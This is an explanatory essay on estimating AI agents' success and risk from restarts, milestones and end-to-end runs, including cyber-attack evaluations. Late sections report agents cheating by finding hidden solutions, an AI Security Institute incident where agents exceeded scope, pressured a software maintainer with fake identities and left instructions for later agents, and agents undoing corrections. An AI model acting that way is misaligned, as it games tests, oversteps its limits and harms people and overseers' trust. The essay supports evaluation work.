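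Drives are also harder to restart partway through than coding tasks. Gao and colleagues wanted to start every car just before its turn, but on Odyssey these starts gave the same outcome as the full drive in only 9 of 12 cases. They therefore used these starts only on HUGSIM and had the models drive the full routes on the other two simulators.

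## Can rare successes be estimated by starting agents partway through a task?

Starting agents partway through a task also lets an evaluator estimate success rates too low to measure with end-to-end runs. Suppose an agent completes a task once in 1,000 attempts on average. There is a 74% chance that 300 end-to-end runs will contain no success (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), in which case the evaluator can't tell this agent from one that never succeeds. Rates this low matter if the task is dangerous or if the agent will attempt it thousands of times.

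Suppose the task has three milestones, and the agent passes each one in 10% of attempts that start from the one before, so its true success rate is 0.1%. The evaluator could instead test each milestone separately 100 times and multiply the three success rates. About ten of each hundred attempts succeed, so the estimate is almost never zero. Its relative standard error is about 54%, so a typical estimate falls between 0.05% and 0.15%. This is imprecise but gives the right order of magnitude, and matching that precision would take about 3,400 end-to-end runs. The 300 short runs also use no more compute than 300 end-to-end runs stopped at the first failure, because nine in ten of those would fail at the first milestone.

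### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach in 2024 to test whether AI agents could carry out dangerous tasks. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, call it the milestone method and write the estimate as

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where Mᵢ means that the agent passes milestone i. This is the earlier product formula with long milestones in place of single steps. The agent starts each milestone as if it had already completed the ones before. Phuong and colleagues prepared these starting points from a human-written solution, so they were gold states.

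The advantage is lower variance. If p is the success rate for the whole task, the relative variance of an estimate from N end-to-end runs is (1/p − 1)/N. With N runs per milestone and independent results, the relative variance of the milestone-based estimate is approximately the sum of (1/pᵢ − 1)/N, where pᵢ is the success rate for milestone i. For three milestones with 10% success rates, this is 27/N, compared with 999/N for end-to-end runs. Højmark and colleagues prove that the sum never exceeds the end-to-end variance. Their proof uses the approximate formula, but the result also holds for the exact variance.

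The method assumes that every successful run passes all the milestones in the given order. If an agent sometimes finishes the task by another route, the estimate leaves out those successes and understates the agent's true success rate. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't remove this bias.

### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues compared the method with end-to-end runs on ten short tasks, using GPT-4o for six and GPT-3.5 for four. The tasks involved running code, working in a terminal and solving logic or mathematics problems, and each milestone depended on the result of the one before. The agent made 100 attempts at each task from start to finish and 100 at each milestone.

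The end-to-end runs had two grading rules. The strict one required the agent to submit the right answer at every milestone in the right order, and the other counted only the final answer.

| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its interval | End to end, strict grading | End to end, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
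| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Debugging | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

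With strict grading, the end-to-end rate fell outside the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task, the agent script task. The 1% end-to-end rate on that task comes from a single success, so chance could explain the mismatch. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten end-to-end rates were above the interval.

Because both gradings use the same end-to-end runs, the difference between the last two columns can't come from restarting the agent. In the scavenger hunt, where each file contains a puzzle leading to the next, 79 runs reached the right final answer but only 46 met the strict rule. The other 33 departed from the prescribed sequence, perhaps by skipping a submission, finding another route, or correcting an intermediate mistake. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks that should suit the method, and they expect a larger bias on open-ended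 work such as debugging a big codebase, where there may be several sensible places to start.

The experiment is much less informative about gold states. For each milestone after the first, Højmark and colleagues picked a random run in which the agent had passed the previous milestone, and continued from its saved text with the same number of messages remaining. The good agreement under strict grading therefore supports restarts from the agent's own state and history, not from a human-written solution. On the agent script task, the group also tried starting the second milestone from a human-written solution, and the estimate rose to 4.3%. Only one of the ten tasks had a success rate below 20%, so the experiment also provides little evidence about accuracy for very rare successes, which are the main reason to use the method.

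### Letting an expert choose the actions

If the agent never passes some milestone, the milestone method gives an estimate of zero. Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N for such cases. At each step, the model generates N candidate actions, and software sorts them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the candidate in position i multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first candidate, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

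This lowers the estimate for steps that the agent would have got right without help. The estimate halves each time the expert chooses the first candidate, even if every candidate is good. In the doubling task, the agent submits 1 and then keeps doubling it. It succeeded in 96% of end-to-end runs, but expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.4% because the expert chose the first candidate eight times in a row (1/2⁸). Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated success on all ten tasks and that its estimates had little relation to the true rates.

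The flaw is in how results are weighted. Importance sampling, an established technique, also makes a rare event happen more often, but it then multiplies each result by the ratio of its probability in ordinary runs to its probability in the altered ones. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used it to study rare failures. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They used data from earlier, clumsier versions of the agent to train a model to predict falls, then tested the final agent mostly from starting positions where the model predicted that a fall was likely. Finding a fall took about 3,100 times fewer episodes than with random testing. Weighting the results gave an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, though the reduction in episodes depends on the earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final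 one.

### Splitting

Engineers use a method that more closely resembles the milestone method. In 1951, Kahn and Harris described a way to simulate particles passing through a barrier. Whenever a particle entered a more important region, they split it into two copies, each with half the weight, and let the copies move independently. In *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities*, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1999) study a version that splits runs at a series of thresholds on the way to the rare event.

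L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, describe how to do this with a fixed number of runs at each stage. The evaluator starts N₀ runs from the beginning and saves the state of the R₁ runs that reach the first threshold. The next N₁ runs start from states picked at random from those R₁, and some states may serve as the start of several runs. R₂ of the new runs reach the second threshold, and the evaluator continues in the same way up to the last threshold, m. The estimate is

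(R₁/N₀) × (R₂/N₁) × … × (Rₘ/Nₘ₋₁)

It looks just like the milestone estimate, but every starting state comes from the system itself.

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities in engineering, uses the same kind of product. It suits problems with no run to continue, such as whether a random combination of loads will make a structure fail. The method makes small random changes to combinations that passed the last threshold and keeps only the new combinations that still pass it.

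Starting runs partway through can greatly reduce the number needed. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider an idealised event with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and 20 thresholds, each of which one run in ten passes. With 1,000 runs per stage, their formula gives a relative standard error of about 42%, while ordinary simulation would practically never produce the event. In that idealised setting, thresholds are most efficient when about 14% of runs pass each one. By that rule, a task that an agent completes once in 1,000 attempts would need three or four thresholds.

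### Why the starting states matter

Suppose an accounts office wants an agent to write a program that imports invoices and then extend it to handle refunds. The first milestone is a working import program, which the agent produces in 100 of 1,000 runs. In 90 of those runs, it writes separate code for each supplier and then completes the extension 10% of the time. In the other 10, it writes general code and completes the extension 60% of the time. It finishes the whole task in 9 + 6 = 15 of the 1,000 runs, or 1.5%.

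| Starting state for the extension | Extension completed | Estimate for the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own import programs, picked at random | 15% | 1.5% |
| A gold state with general code | 60% | 6% |
| A gold state in a style the agent finds confusing | 3% | 0.3% |

With splitting, about nine in ten restarts begin from separate code for each supplier, the same share as in the end-to-end runs, so the estimate is right on average. A good programmer who prepares a gold state would probably write general code, which would make the estimate four times too high. If the agent finds the programmer's style confusing, the estimate could instead be too low. All of these import programs pass the test for the first milestone.

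L'Ecuyer and colleagues call the mix of states in which runs first reach a threshold its entrance distribution. For the example, the second factor in the milestone formula is an average over this distribution:

P(M₂ | M₁) = G(x₁)p(x₁) + G(x₂)p(x₂) + …

Here G(x) is the share of successful runs that arrive in state x, and p(x) is the chance of passing the next milestone from there. A test from a gold state measures p(x) for a single x. This is enough if the chance is the same from every state the agent might reach, as it nearly would be if the milestone were a single number in a file and the agent's history didn't matter. A codebase, however, can differ in many ways that affect later work. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on an agent's chances has to assume that no state the agent reaches in use is more favourable than the prepared one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026)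 call this the transport assumption in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, and tests from prepared states don't check it.

Splitting gives an unbiased estimate with any number of stages. Each restart begins from a state drawn at random from the entrance distribution, so on average it has the right chance of reaching the next threshold. The runs that reach it also provide the right mix of starting states for the following stage.

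An individual estimate can still be far off, because chance in the first stage affects everything that follows. In 100 first-stage runs, the agent in the example would produce only one general import program on average, and none at all 37% of the time. With 100 restarts, the relative standard error is about 50%. A formula that treats the two stages as independent gives 39%, so a confidence interval based on it would be too narrow. More restarts from the same few states help only a little. The evaluator needs more first-stage runs to see the full variety of states.

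### Successes that miss a milestone

Ordinary splitting still requires every success to pass every threshold. Højmark and colleagues suggest adapting a related technique, weighted ensemble sampling, which doesn't have this restriction. At each checkpoint, the evaluator sorts the runs into groups by apparent progress, then copies or drops runs so that each group has a similar number. The evaluator keeps each group's total weight the same and divides it equally among the group's runs.

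Suppose 10 of 100 runs have passed a milestone at the checkpoint and 90 have not. The evaluator continues 50 runs from each group, so each continued run has a weight of 0.1/50 = 0.002 in the first group and 0.9/50 = 0.018 in the second. If five runs in the first group finish the task and one in the second finishes it by another route, the estimate is 5 × 0.002 + 0.018 = 2.8%. The milestone method would give 1%. In a weighted ensemble, the milestone only determines how the evaluator allocates runs, so a poorly chosen one makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

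In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested this on partly written responses. In one experiment, a small language model continued a children's story. The rare event was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling would produce no toxic continuations about 84% of the time.

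The method's benefit depended on how it measured progress. When it grouped early drafts by the model's internal activity and later ones by a toxicity score, the best versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. With the toxicity score alone, it needed more than twice as many samples as plain sampling, and with random grouping more than five times as many. The twofold saving is far below what the idealised formulas predict, and it required access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have.

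### From single responses to agents

Most of the recent work on rare events in language models also concerns single responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to find prompts that lead to increasingly severe behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, but only on single-turn queries because computing power was limited, and leaves longer interactions to future work. Extending the method to conversations would require a model of how the user responds. Nobody seems to have published a full test of splitting on multistep agents.

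Part of the difficulty is technical. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives two conditions for these methods: the evaluator must be able to resume a simulation from a saved state, and each continuation must use fresh randomness. For an agent, the saved state has to include its history as well as files and running programs. New tools make this easier. In *BunshinRL*, Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) describe a way to copy an agent's entire live workspace, including memory, running processes and the graphical interface. They built it to speed up training, but an evaluator could use such copies for restarts. A copy wouldn't restore anything outside the workspace, such as an email that has already reached a supplier. The second condition fails if the model always gives the same output for the same input, because every copy would then repeat the same run.

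*AgentWorld* (2026), a simulation for testing agents, already restarts them partway through a task. It saves the state at each required point of one guided run, then lets the agent continue by itself from each point, eight times by default. The evaluator repeats this after an attack, such as tampering with a tool's output, and compares the success rates to estimate how much one disturbance harms the final result. This is not splitting, because all the saved states come from a single guided run and not from the range of states the agent would reach alone.

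Another difficulty is finding a measure of progress. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, argue that most unwanted behaviours are all-or-nothing, since an agent either tries to hack a website or doesn't. They compared methods that look for rare behaviours using only yes-or-no labels, on 21 tasks with a small model, and found none that both needed little compute and was faithful to how the behaviour normally occurs. A long task usually has more measurable signs of progress, such as tests passed or files found, so splitting is probably better suited to estimating rare successes than to estimating sudden misbehaviour.

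Splitting also needs at least one success at each stage. If no run passes the first milestone, the agent has produced no state from which to start the next stage, and the evaluator can test later milestones only from prepared gold states.

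## What does each kind of result say about the risk of deploying an agent?

An agent can do harm by completing a harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network, or by damaging something when it fails at ordinary work, such as paying invoices. For a harmful task, the evaluator needs to know how often the agent could succeed, so a test that understates the agent's ability gives false reassurance. For ordinary work, the evaluator also needs to know how much damage the agent does when it fails, because this can differ greatly between agents with the same success rate.

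### What 30 failures rule out

If an agent fails a harmful task in all 30 end-to-end runs, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is no higher than 9.5%. An agent with a success rate of q has a (1 − q)³⁰ chance of failing 30 times in a row, which is 5% when q is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

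The limit applies to a single attempt, but users can try again. If each attempt has a 9.5% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

An end-to-end result also applies only under the conditions of the test, including the token budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks where an agent has to carry out a long attack. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed a range called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Even many failures at 10 million tokens would have been weak evidence about what the same models could do with more. AISI also found that the computation an agent needs grows with the time a task takes a human, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For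 the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased their 80% time horizon on separate cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The same cap has less effect on tests of single stages, because each stage is shorter.

### Retries and saved progress

A user who tries again may not have to start from the beginning. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how much this matters for a task with k milestones that the agent must pass in order. In their model, each attempt at the next milestone succeeds with probability p, and the user can make up to B attempts in total.

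If each failure erases all progress, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a streak can start at B − k + 1 places in the B attempts, and the probability of a streak at any given place is pᵏ. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − k + 1)pᵏ, or about Bpᵏ when B is large and p is small. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the k successes can fall anywhere in the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose them, so the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k! as long as Bp is small. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the risk if failures erase progress, and multiplies it by roughly 16 if the agent keeps its milestones.

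Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published result. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues had tested two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models on a task with four milestones, ten times from a prepared state at each milestone, and both models failed all 40 tests. Phuong and colleagues put the chance that one complete trial would succeed below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts the same 40 failures would cover if the total risk had to stay below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 attempts if each failure erases everything, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. (A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the 169 to 185.)

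An agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time has a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 tests, so the record of 40 failures is only just consistent with such an agent. In 169 attempts, this agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing if it loses all its progress at each failure, but a more than 99.9% chance if it keeps its progress.

Testing can't always make up for this. To show that the risk over a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 tests without a success if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if progress is kept.

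Many tasks fall between these extremes, because a user can save progress at some points and not others. Suppose the user can save only after the third of four milestones. An agent that gets that far can retry the fourth from the saved point, and with enough attempts it will almost certainly pass, so failures in tests of the fourth milestone give little reassurance. The evaluator should use nearly all the tests on the first three, which the agent has to pass in a single run.

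There is some evidence that progress survives failed attempts in practice. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using what a different model had already done to a target system. Copying an agent's files after each milestone would have the same effect. But a defended network might detect a failed attempt and lock the attacker out, in which case the attacker would lose more than the progress made so far.

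### An assumption the tests can't check

All these limits depend on the transport assumption from the previous section, that an agent's chance of passing a milestone in use is never higher than its chance from the prepared state. Most coding agents do worse on their own code than on the evaluator's, so the chance from the prepared state may often overstate the chance in use. But the assumption has to hold after every possible history, not just on average.

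Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show with an example that tests from prepared states can underestimate an agent's chance of completing a whole task when one hidden cause decides every attempt. Suppose an agent knows the software on one target in ten. It passes both of a task's milestones on those targets and neither on the others. When each milestone is tested from a prepared state on a randomly chosen target, the agent passes 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 10%, because an agent that has passed the first milestone must be on a target it knows.

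The limits can also be too low if the agent learns from its failures or finds a route that avoids one of the milestones. More tests from the same prepared states would not reveal any of these problems.

### Stage scores and complete attacks

Cyber evaluations provide the most direct comparisons between stage-by-stage and complete results. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, tested eight models on 40 tasks from professional security competitions. Each task asks the agent to find a secret string. In the unguided mode, the agent works on the task alone. In the guided mode, the evaluator asks it a series of questions about intermediate steps and then moves on after each answer, until the last question asks for the secret itself. These are the results for the five models that answered the most questions correctly:

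| Model | Average share of questions answered | Tasks completed with guidance | Tasks completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 46.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.9% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.8% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |

The model with the best score on the intermediate questions completed only four of the 40 tasks, with or without guidance. An average over questions weights an easy question the same as the one that requires most of the work. An agent can also complete a task without answering every intermediate question correctly. In one guided run, GPT-4o got the second of five questions wrong and still found the secret.

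The effect of guidance is uncertain. Each model had one attempt per task, so a single task changes a score by 2.5 points. The guided mode also isn't a full gold-state reset, since the agent's memory carries over from one question to the next. The agent can learn from the questions what to look for, and it could take up to five actions per question, compared with 15 for a whole unguided task.

Models are much better now, but they still complete full attacks less reliably than separate tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest separate tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. The same version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and a second range in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every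 attempt under the same token cap, and the sixth on every attempt without the cap. It completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

The separate tasks aren't stages of the ranges, so this gap doesn't measure how much the models lose by building on their own work. The gap could arise without any such loss. An agent with an independent 98.4% chance of passing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones would complete 60% of runs. A few perfect scores on separate tasks aren't enough to distinguish a 98.4% pass rate from 100%. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the completion rate, since 6 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

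Even these complete runs begin from a prepared state. The agent already has access to the network, and nobody defends it. The results therefore leave out the work of gaining access and any response from a defender.

The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. In July 2026, AISI tested two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that on 70 separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and V4-Pro fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI saw broadly similar results on its other ranges. An evaluator who used only separate tasks would have overestimated how close these models were to the leading ones on long attacks.

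A likely reason, reported in *CyScenarioBench* by the security company Irregular, is that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or deal with their own errors. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. But such tests seem more likely to overestimate the chance that an agent completes an attack alone, because they leave out the parts where models often fail. Irregular's conclusion makes more sense for harm that an agent causes through its own errors.

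### When a person can close the gap

An agent that can't complete a harmful task alone may still be dangerous if its user can do the part it fails. Suppose a task has four stages, and the agent passes them 90%, 90%, 2% and 90% of the time. Alone, it completes the task in 1.5% of runs, and 30 end-to-end runs have a 64% chance of including no success. If a person does the third stage and hands the result back, the completion rate rises to 73%.

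A gold-state test resembles an agent working with a skilled helper, because the evaluator replaces a failed stage with correct work. Stage scores are therefore better evidence than end-to-end failures of what an agent could do with expert help. But they apply to a helper who can repair every stage, and such a person needs the agent less. The greater concern is someone who lacks several of the necessary skills but has the one the agent lacks. That person also has to notice which stage failed, and the agent has to continue from somebody else's work.

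Cybench contains a small example of such help, since somebody who already knew how to solve a task could have asked questions similar to its guiding questions. With three attempts per task and a more flexible interface, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 20.0% of tasks alone and 27.5% with the guiding questions. The hardest task it solved alone had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the hardest it solved with the questions had taken just over two hours.

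The evidence is mixed on how much skill the person using an agent needs. In a three-day competition reported by SecurityBrief, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as those without, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, but less-skilled teams had weaker results. The teams were not randomly assigned, so those with agents may have differed in other ways. RAND's title makes the opposite point about novices, but its tests used vulnerable systems without active defenders, and RAND calls for harder tests.

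### Harm after the agent's own mistakes

For ordinary work, the main problem with resets is that the evaluator never sees how an agent responds to its own mistakes. Suppose the accounts office's agent extracts the wrong total in 20% of runs. In 5% of those runs, it later notices that the figures don't match and changes the supplier's record to make them agree, so one run in 100 ends with a corrupted record. In a reset evaluation, the agent would score 80% for extraction. It would never change the supplier's record, however many times the test was run, because the evaluator gives it the correct €1,200 before the mismatch can arise.

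In the AppWorld experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated a change when its history wrongly showed that the first try had failed. An evaluator using full gold-state resets would rarely see this, because the agent's history would always be correct.

A reset can also erase evidence of harm done within a step. If the evaluator checks only for a file with the right total, an agent that also deletes two other files still passes, and the evaluator then replaces the whole folder. The same agent can also pass an end-to-end run if the final check covers only the ledger, but there the files stay missing and may cause problems that somebody notices.

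### Late steps and long sessions

End-to-end runs provide little evidence about steps that the agent rarely reaches. Suppose the office's agent also has to pay the supplier at the end of a long task, and only 5 of 100 runs get that far before failing or running out of budget. If none of the five makes an improper payment, the true rate of improper payments at that step could be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for the 30 failures. A better version of the agent that reached the payment step in 80 of 100 runs would have 16 times as many opportunities to make an improper payment.

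Fail-stop scoring ends runs earlier, so even fewer reach the payment. Starting every run just before the payment would provide more observations of that step, but only with a correct invoice and a tidy history. An agent that has spent hours failing to reconcile an account may behave differently.

Some behavior appears only when an agent carries what it has learned from one task to the next. In a pilot that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration error left the correct solutions hidden in the repository's history. In long coding sessions, agents learned from the early tasks to look there, and by the third task they had a 100% success rate. This never happened when each task started in a fresh session, because the reset removed what the agent had discovered. Both sets of runs were end to end within each task, so the difference came from the reset between tasks. An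 evaluator who looked only at the scores could have mistaken the cheating for excellent work.

A single pilot with a faulty setup doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but there is other evidence that agents exploit weaknesses in tests. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Short tests before release may also miss what agents do over longer periods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's account, the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. Anthropic was most worried about long runs on networks, which had been hard to test in a short time.

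### Actions that no reset can undo

An evaluator can restore files and databases but can't undo an agent's effects outside the test. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber evaluation 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

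The average was 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five of its 43 runs, and only one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI had given each agent a separate test environment, but material that earlier agents had left on the internet was still there. This is another case of progress carrying over from one attempt to the next, and it makes the usual statistical limits unreliable, since they assume that one run can't affect another.

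Difficulty seems to have contributed to agents going beyond their intended scope. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task otherwise. But agents also exceeded their scope in runs where they had everything they needed, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the behaviour. Giving the agent a correct state whenever it got stuck would have removed some of the pressure to exceed its scope. AISI's conditions were deliberately permissive, so the rate of this behaviour doesn't carry over to ordinary use. In September 2026, AISI found in simulations that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made similar unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

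A much larger search suggests that serious incidents of this kind are rare. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. All four happened in cyber evaluations where Claude was told it had no internet access but a configuration error had connected it.

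The search could find only incidents that left signs of internet access, so it provides little evidence about harms such as a deleted folder or a payment to the wrong supplier through an office's own software. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often agents take irreversible harmful actions in ordinary work with and without resets.

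## How should an evaluation combine the two?

Evaluators should choose a test based on how people will use the agent. Gold-state tests suit work that somebody corrects after every step, and end-to-end runs suit unattended work, but most uses fall in between. A programmer might review an agent's code once an hour, and an accountant might check the ledger every Friday. An evaluator can therefore test several intervals between corrections.

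Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time and never repairs its own errors, and that a reviewer restores correct work at the end of every interval:

| Steps between reviews | Intervals that end without an error | Reviews per task | Reviews per task that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 77% | 4 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 60% | 2 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 36% | 1 | 0.6 |

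Reviewing less often saves a lot of checking, but each correction may mean redoing up to 20 steps instead of one. When reviews are far apart, an agent would do better than this if it catches its own mistakes and worse if it gets confused by its own work.

There is some evidence that errors get harder to fix the longer they stand. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents. They stopped each replay at the decisive error or up to 25 steps later, then let the same agent continue. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task in 29% of cases when it resumed right after the error and in 19% when it resumed 15 steps later. No agent recovered after 25 steps, when the error was no longer in the 20 screenshots the agents could see. However, the percentages imply that Opus 4.8 had only seven cases at 25 steps, and only the longer runs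 could be tested at that interval. Testing the same errors at every interval would give a fairer comparison.

A full gold-state reset also represents an ideal reviewer, who catches every error and whose corrections last. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) reports a control experiment in which software corrected an error before the agent continued, and the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. If an office's reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the evaluator can correct a random 80%.

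### Restarting from snapshots

Snapshots let an evaluator get both kinds of result from the same runs. The agent works from start to finish, and after each step the software saves the environment and the agent's history. The evaluator can later restore any snapshot and let the agent continue from there.

An evaluator can usefully compare the agent's success on the same step from a good state it reached by itself, a damaged state it reached by itself, and a gold state. The difference in success between the good and damaged states estimates the harm the error does. The difference between the gold state and the agent's own good state shows the effect of working with the agent's own files and history when they contain no known error. If that effect is large, the evaluator can replace only the files or only the history, as in the two-by-two design described earlier.

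This comparison also tests an assumption that Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) make for training purposes in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*: once an agent reaches a milestone, how it got there hardly affects the rest of the task. If that is true, the agent should do about equally well from any good state.

A snapshot has to include more than the files the agent was asked to change. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a coding agent may also install packages, fill databases and start services. *RippleCP* (2026) saves the workspace files and reconstructs the history from a transcript, but doesn't save running programs. The method in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) also saves running programs, including a browser's memory, but has to close network connections when it restores them.

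The history also has to come from the same moment as the files. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the two together after every turn. *Planarian* (2026) restores only the environment, so the agent remembers its failed attempts. That could help someone using the agent, but in an evaluation it would give the restarted agent information it didn't have at that point in the original run.

No snapshot can restore the outside world, where a website may have changed or a login may have expired. For the invoice task, an evaluator can use a private mail server, script the supplier's replies, and fix the clock and exchange rate. Restarting some runs from their own snapshots without changing anything also helps. If the restarted runs do better or worse on average than uninterrupted runs, the restoration is affecting the results.

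Developers already use snapshots of this kind for training. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a way to collect successful runs on tasks that computer-use agents couldn't otherwise finish. A planning agent divides the task into milestones, each with its own check. When an attempt passes a check, the system saves the workspace and the agent's context, and new attempts at the next milestone start from there. The system can also keep some failed states from which recovery looks possible. The original checker then tests the final result against all the task's requirements.

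In one example, the agent built a greenhouse café in 3D-modelling software. Three attempts started from the same saved scene, with the structure and equipment already complete. One left the glass opaque and failed, and the other two passed.

This search doesn't measure how often the agent would succeed on its own, because it keeps only the best branches. To estimate a success rate, an evaluator would have to record every attempt and choose the starting states at random, as in the splitting methods described earlier.

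### Direct tests of recovery

A damaged snapshot can also serve as a recovery test. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, built such tests for five computer-use agents on Linux and Windows desktops. They collected each agent's successful runs, replayed the recorded actions three times, and kept the runs that succeeded every time. They then chose a target point in each run and had the same model deliberately go off course from there, usually by one action in the short tests and up to five in the long ones.

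The agent then had a limited number of steps to get back. A recovery counted only if the screen matched the target almost exactly and replaying the rest of the original actions completed the task. The replay detects damage that doesn't show on the screen, such as a changed setting.

When the agents simply continued with the task, they rarely met this standard. Within two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met it in 27% of the Linux tests and EvoCUA-32B in 1%. When Bang and colleagues showed the agents the target state and told them to return to it, the success rate rose by an average of 18 percentage points. They conclude that the agents can recover but seldom try.

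The low rates probably understate how often agents recover in the ordinary sense. If an agent fixes the mistake and moves on, its screen no longer matches the target, so it fails the test. This may be why Sonnet 4.6's rate fell to 6% when it had up to ten steps. Some of the 18-point gain may come from telling the agent which state to aim for.

Another of their experiments is closer to a snapshot comparison. They took 83 failed runs by EvoCUA-32B, used an AI model to find the first error in each, and restarted the agent just before that error. With a few attempts, this worked better than starting the task over, but the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew to five.

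Adding automatic error detection and recovery to complete runs had small, mixed effects:

| Model | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Each figure averages only two runs of the benchmark, and none of the changes is large compared with the variation between runs.

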